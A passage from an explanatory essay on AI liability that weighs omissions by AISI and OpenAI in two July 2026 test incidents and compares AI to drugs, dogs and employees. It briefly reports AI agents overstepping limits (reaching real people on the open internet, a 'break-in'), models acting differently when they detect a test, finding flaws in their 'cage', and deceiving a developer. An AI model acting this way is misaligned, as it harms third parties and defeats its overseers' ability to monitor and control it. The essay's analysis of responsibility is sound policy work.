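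Under this test, one of AISI's two omissions is easier to excuse than the other. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, and explained that such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models trained to behave well. If other testers believed the same, that is a fair excuse for July 2026, but not for any later evaluation. Open internet access is harder to excuse, because AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. OpenAI's lack of monitoring is also hard to excuse, because it was already monitoring most of its internal coding agents.

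A precaution that would be a small burden if the whole industry adopted it may be a large one for a company that adopts it alone, if it delays the company's model by a month and rivals do not wait. That is a reason to blame each company somewhat less, and a strong reason for lawmakers to require the precaution of everyone. Competition is a weak excuse when the precaution takes little time. Running an existing monitor on one more test, for example, would probably not have made OpenAI fall behind its rivals.

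### Cars, drugs, dogs and employees

Because there are few rulings on AI to compare, people borrow analogies from other fields. In *AI is Like…* (2023), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI from policy debates. He warned that unexamined analogies can steer lawmakers and judges, though he did not argue that people should stop using analogies.

In 1896 a New York court had to choose between two comparisons to decide whether a steamboat company must pay for a theft from a passenger's cabin. Innkeepers had to pay for thefts from guests' rooms even without proof of carelessness, but railways had to pay for thefts from sleeping cars only if carelessness was proved. The court decided that a cabin was more like a room at an inn, so the company had to pay.

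| Compared with | What an AI system shares with it | Where an AI system differs |
|---|---|---|
| A defective product | The maker designs and tests it, and users cannot inspect the inside | Both July incidents happened in testing, and the victims were not users |
| A drug | Its makers cannot predict all its effects from its design | A model may behave differently when it detects a test |
| A dangerous animal | It can act in ways its keeper did not choose | The developer trained the behaviour, and the system can find flaws in its cage |
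| An employee | It carries out tasks for the company's benefit | It cannot commit a legal wrong, and no one can sack or sue it |
| A nuclear reactor | A rare accident could harm people far away | Anyone with the files can copy it, whereas inspectors can count uranium |

Comparing AI with drugs suggests that a regulator should approve a model before anyone sells it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does this for medical devices that use AI. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250, according to Rost, but most were narrow systems and none used generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. The FDA has also begun to let makers get advance approval for planned changes to a device, which is a useful idea for a technology that changes so fast.

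Approval before sale would not have prevented either July incident, since both happened in tests of the kind that approval would require. Drug trials are a closer comparison, since a company needs permission before it gives a new drug to people, and in many large trials an independent committee can recommend stopping early. The comparison is still imperfect, because patients in a trial have consented to the risk and Hugging Face had not.

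The law on animals suggests a more specific verdict. The keeper of a tiger has traditionally had to pay for any harm it does, however careful the keeper was. The owner of a dog had to pay only if they already knew it was dangerous, for instance because it had bitten somebody. If OpenAI's agents were like a dog, the sighting in late May would be the first bite. This comparison shows why the warning matters but leaves out the training, in which OpenAI was more like an owner who had been feeding the dog after it broke through fences, without realising what it was learning.

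The comparison with employees fits how agents work, since OpenAI's agents were trying to complete a task the company had given them. An employer is liable for harm its staff wrongfully cause in the course of their work. But the victim must first show that the employee did wrong, and a court cannot find a model careless, because only people and organisations owe a duty of care. A judge would have to ask whether a person who did the same things would have been at fault, which is close to what Ramakrishnan proposes.

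These comparisons are useful for different questions, so it would be a mistake to apply one of them to everything. A knife is like a gun if the question is about weapons and like a teaspoon if it is about cutlery. Similarly, a judge can use the drug trial as a guide to how closely a company should supervise a test, and the dog as a guide to what a warning changes.

### Written codes need comparisons too

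Someone who distrusts analogy might prefer to judge developers by a written code, but applying a code also takes comparison. Alexander reports Sunstein's view that even applying a ban on cars in a park requires seeing that a green Honda is like the blue Ford the lawmakers pictured. Alexander replies that this is a factual inquiry into what the lawmakers meant, a difference that hardly matters for the Honda.

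In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the defendant had transported a stolen aeroplane across state lines. Federal law forbade this for a stolen "motor vehicle", which it defined to include cars, lorries, motorcycles and any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails. An aeroplane fits that last description, but the Supreme Court held that the law did not cover it, because the general words had to be read in the light of the examples before them, which were all land vehicles.

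A judge applying SB 53 may have to make a similar comparison to decide how much a model's deception of its developer must raise the risk of catastrophe before the law covers it. The other kinds of critical safety incident all involve death, injury or catastrophe, so the judge may well ask whether the event is comparably serious. The answer could determine whether OpenAI had to report the break-in.

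The word "harm" raises the same difficulty. To decide whether the maintainer's wasted time in the AISI incident counts as harm, a judge will compare it with something that clearly does, such as the theft of a password. Comparisons are less likely to mislead when a rule contains a number. People can count 72 hours without an analogy, but they need one to decide which event started that period.

### Safeguards for a panel

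The simplest safeguard is to record which feature justified the verdict and what would have changed the verdict. Alexander points out that later judges see an earlier case only through the written opinion, which usually leaves out facts the court thought unimportant. A panel should therefore also record the facts it thought favored neither side, since a later panel may find that one of them mattered.

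The panel should then look for counter-cases, which have the same feature but seem to deserve a different verdict. Suppose it proposes that AISI was at fault because it let agents onto the open internet with their filters off. A tester who had done this in 2023, with a model that could barely write a working program, would have put nobody in much danger. Most people would excuse that tester, so the reason must include the model's ability. Another tester might have had staff watching a capable model throughout, ready to stop it. If the panel would excuse that tester too, the reason must also include the lack of supervision. The panel might end up with "at fault for letting a highly capable model reach the internet unwatched", which is narrower than the first draft and much easier to defend.

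Rulings on safeguards should also carry a review date. An annual review may be too slow, because on METR's trend the length of tasks that models can complete triples in about six months. Rulings on honesty do not need a review date, because hiding an incident does not become more acceptable as models improve.

A ruling that excuses a company for omitting a precaution should lapse unless the panel renews it, because the excuse weakens as models become more capable. A ruling that demands a precaution can stay in force until somebody shows that a better precaution has replaced it. If a panel had excused open internet access for one year in early 2025, the excuse would have expired months before AISI's tests of July 2026, and AISI would have had to ask again whether the models were still weak enough.
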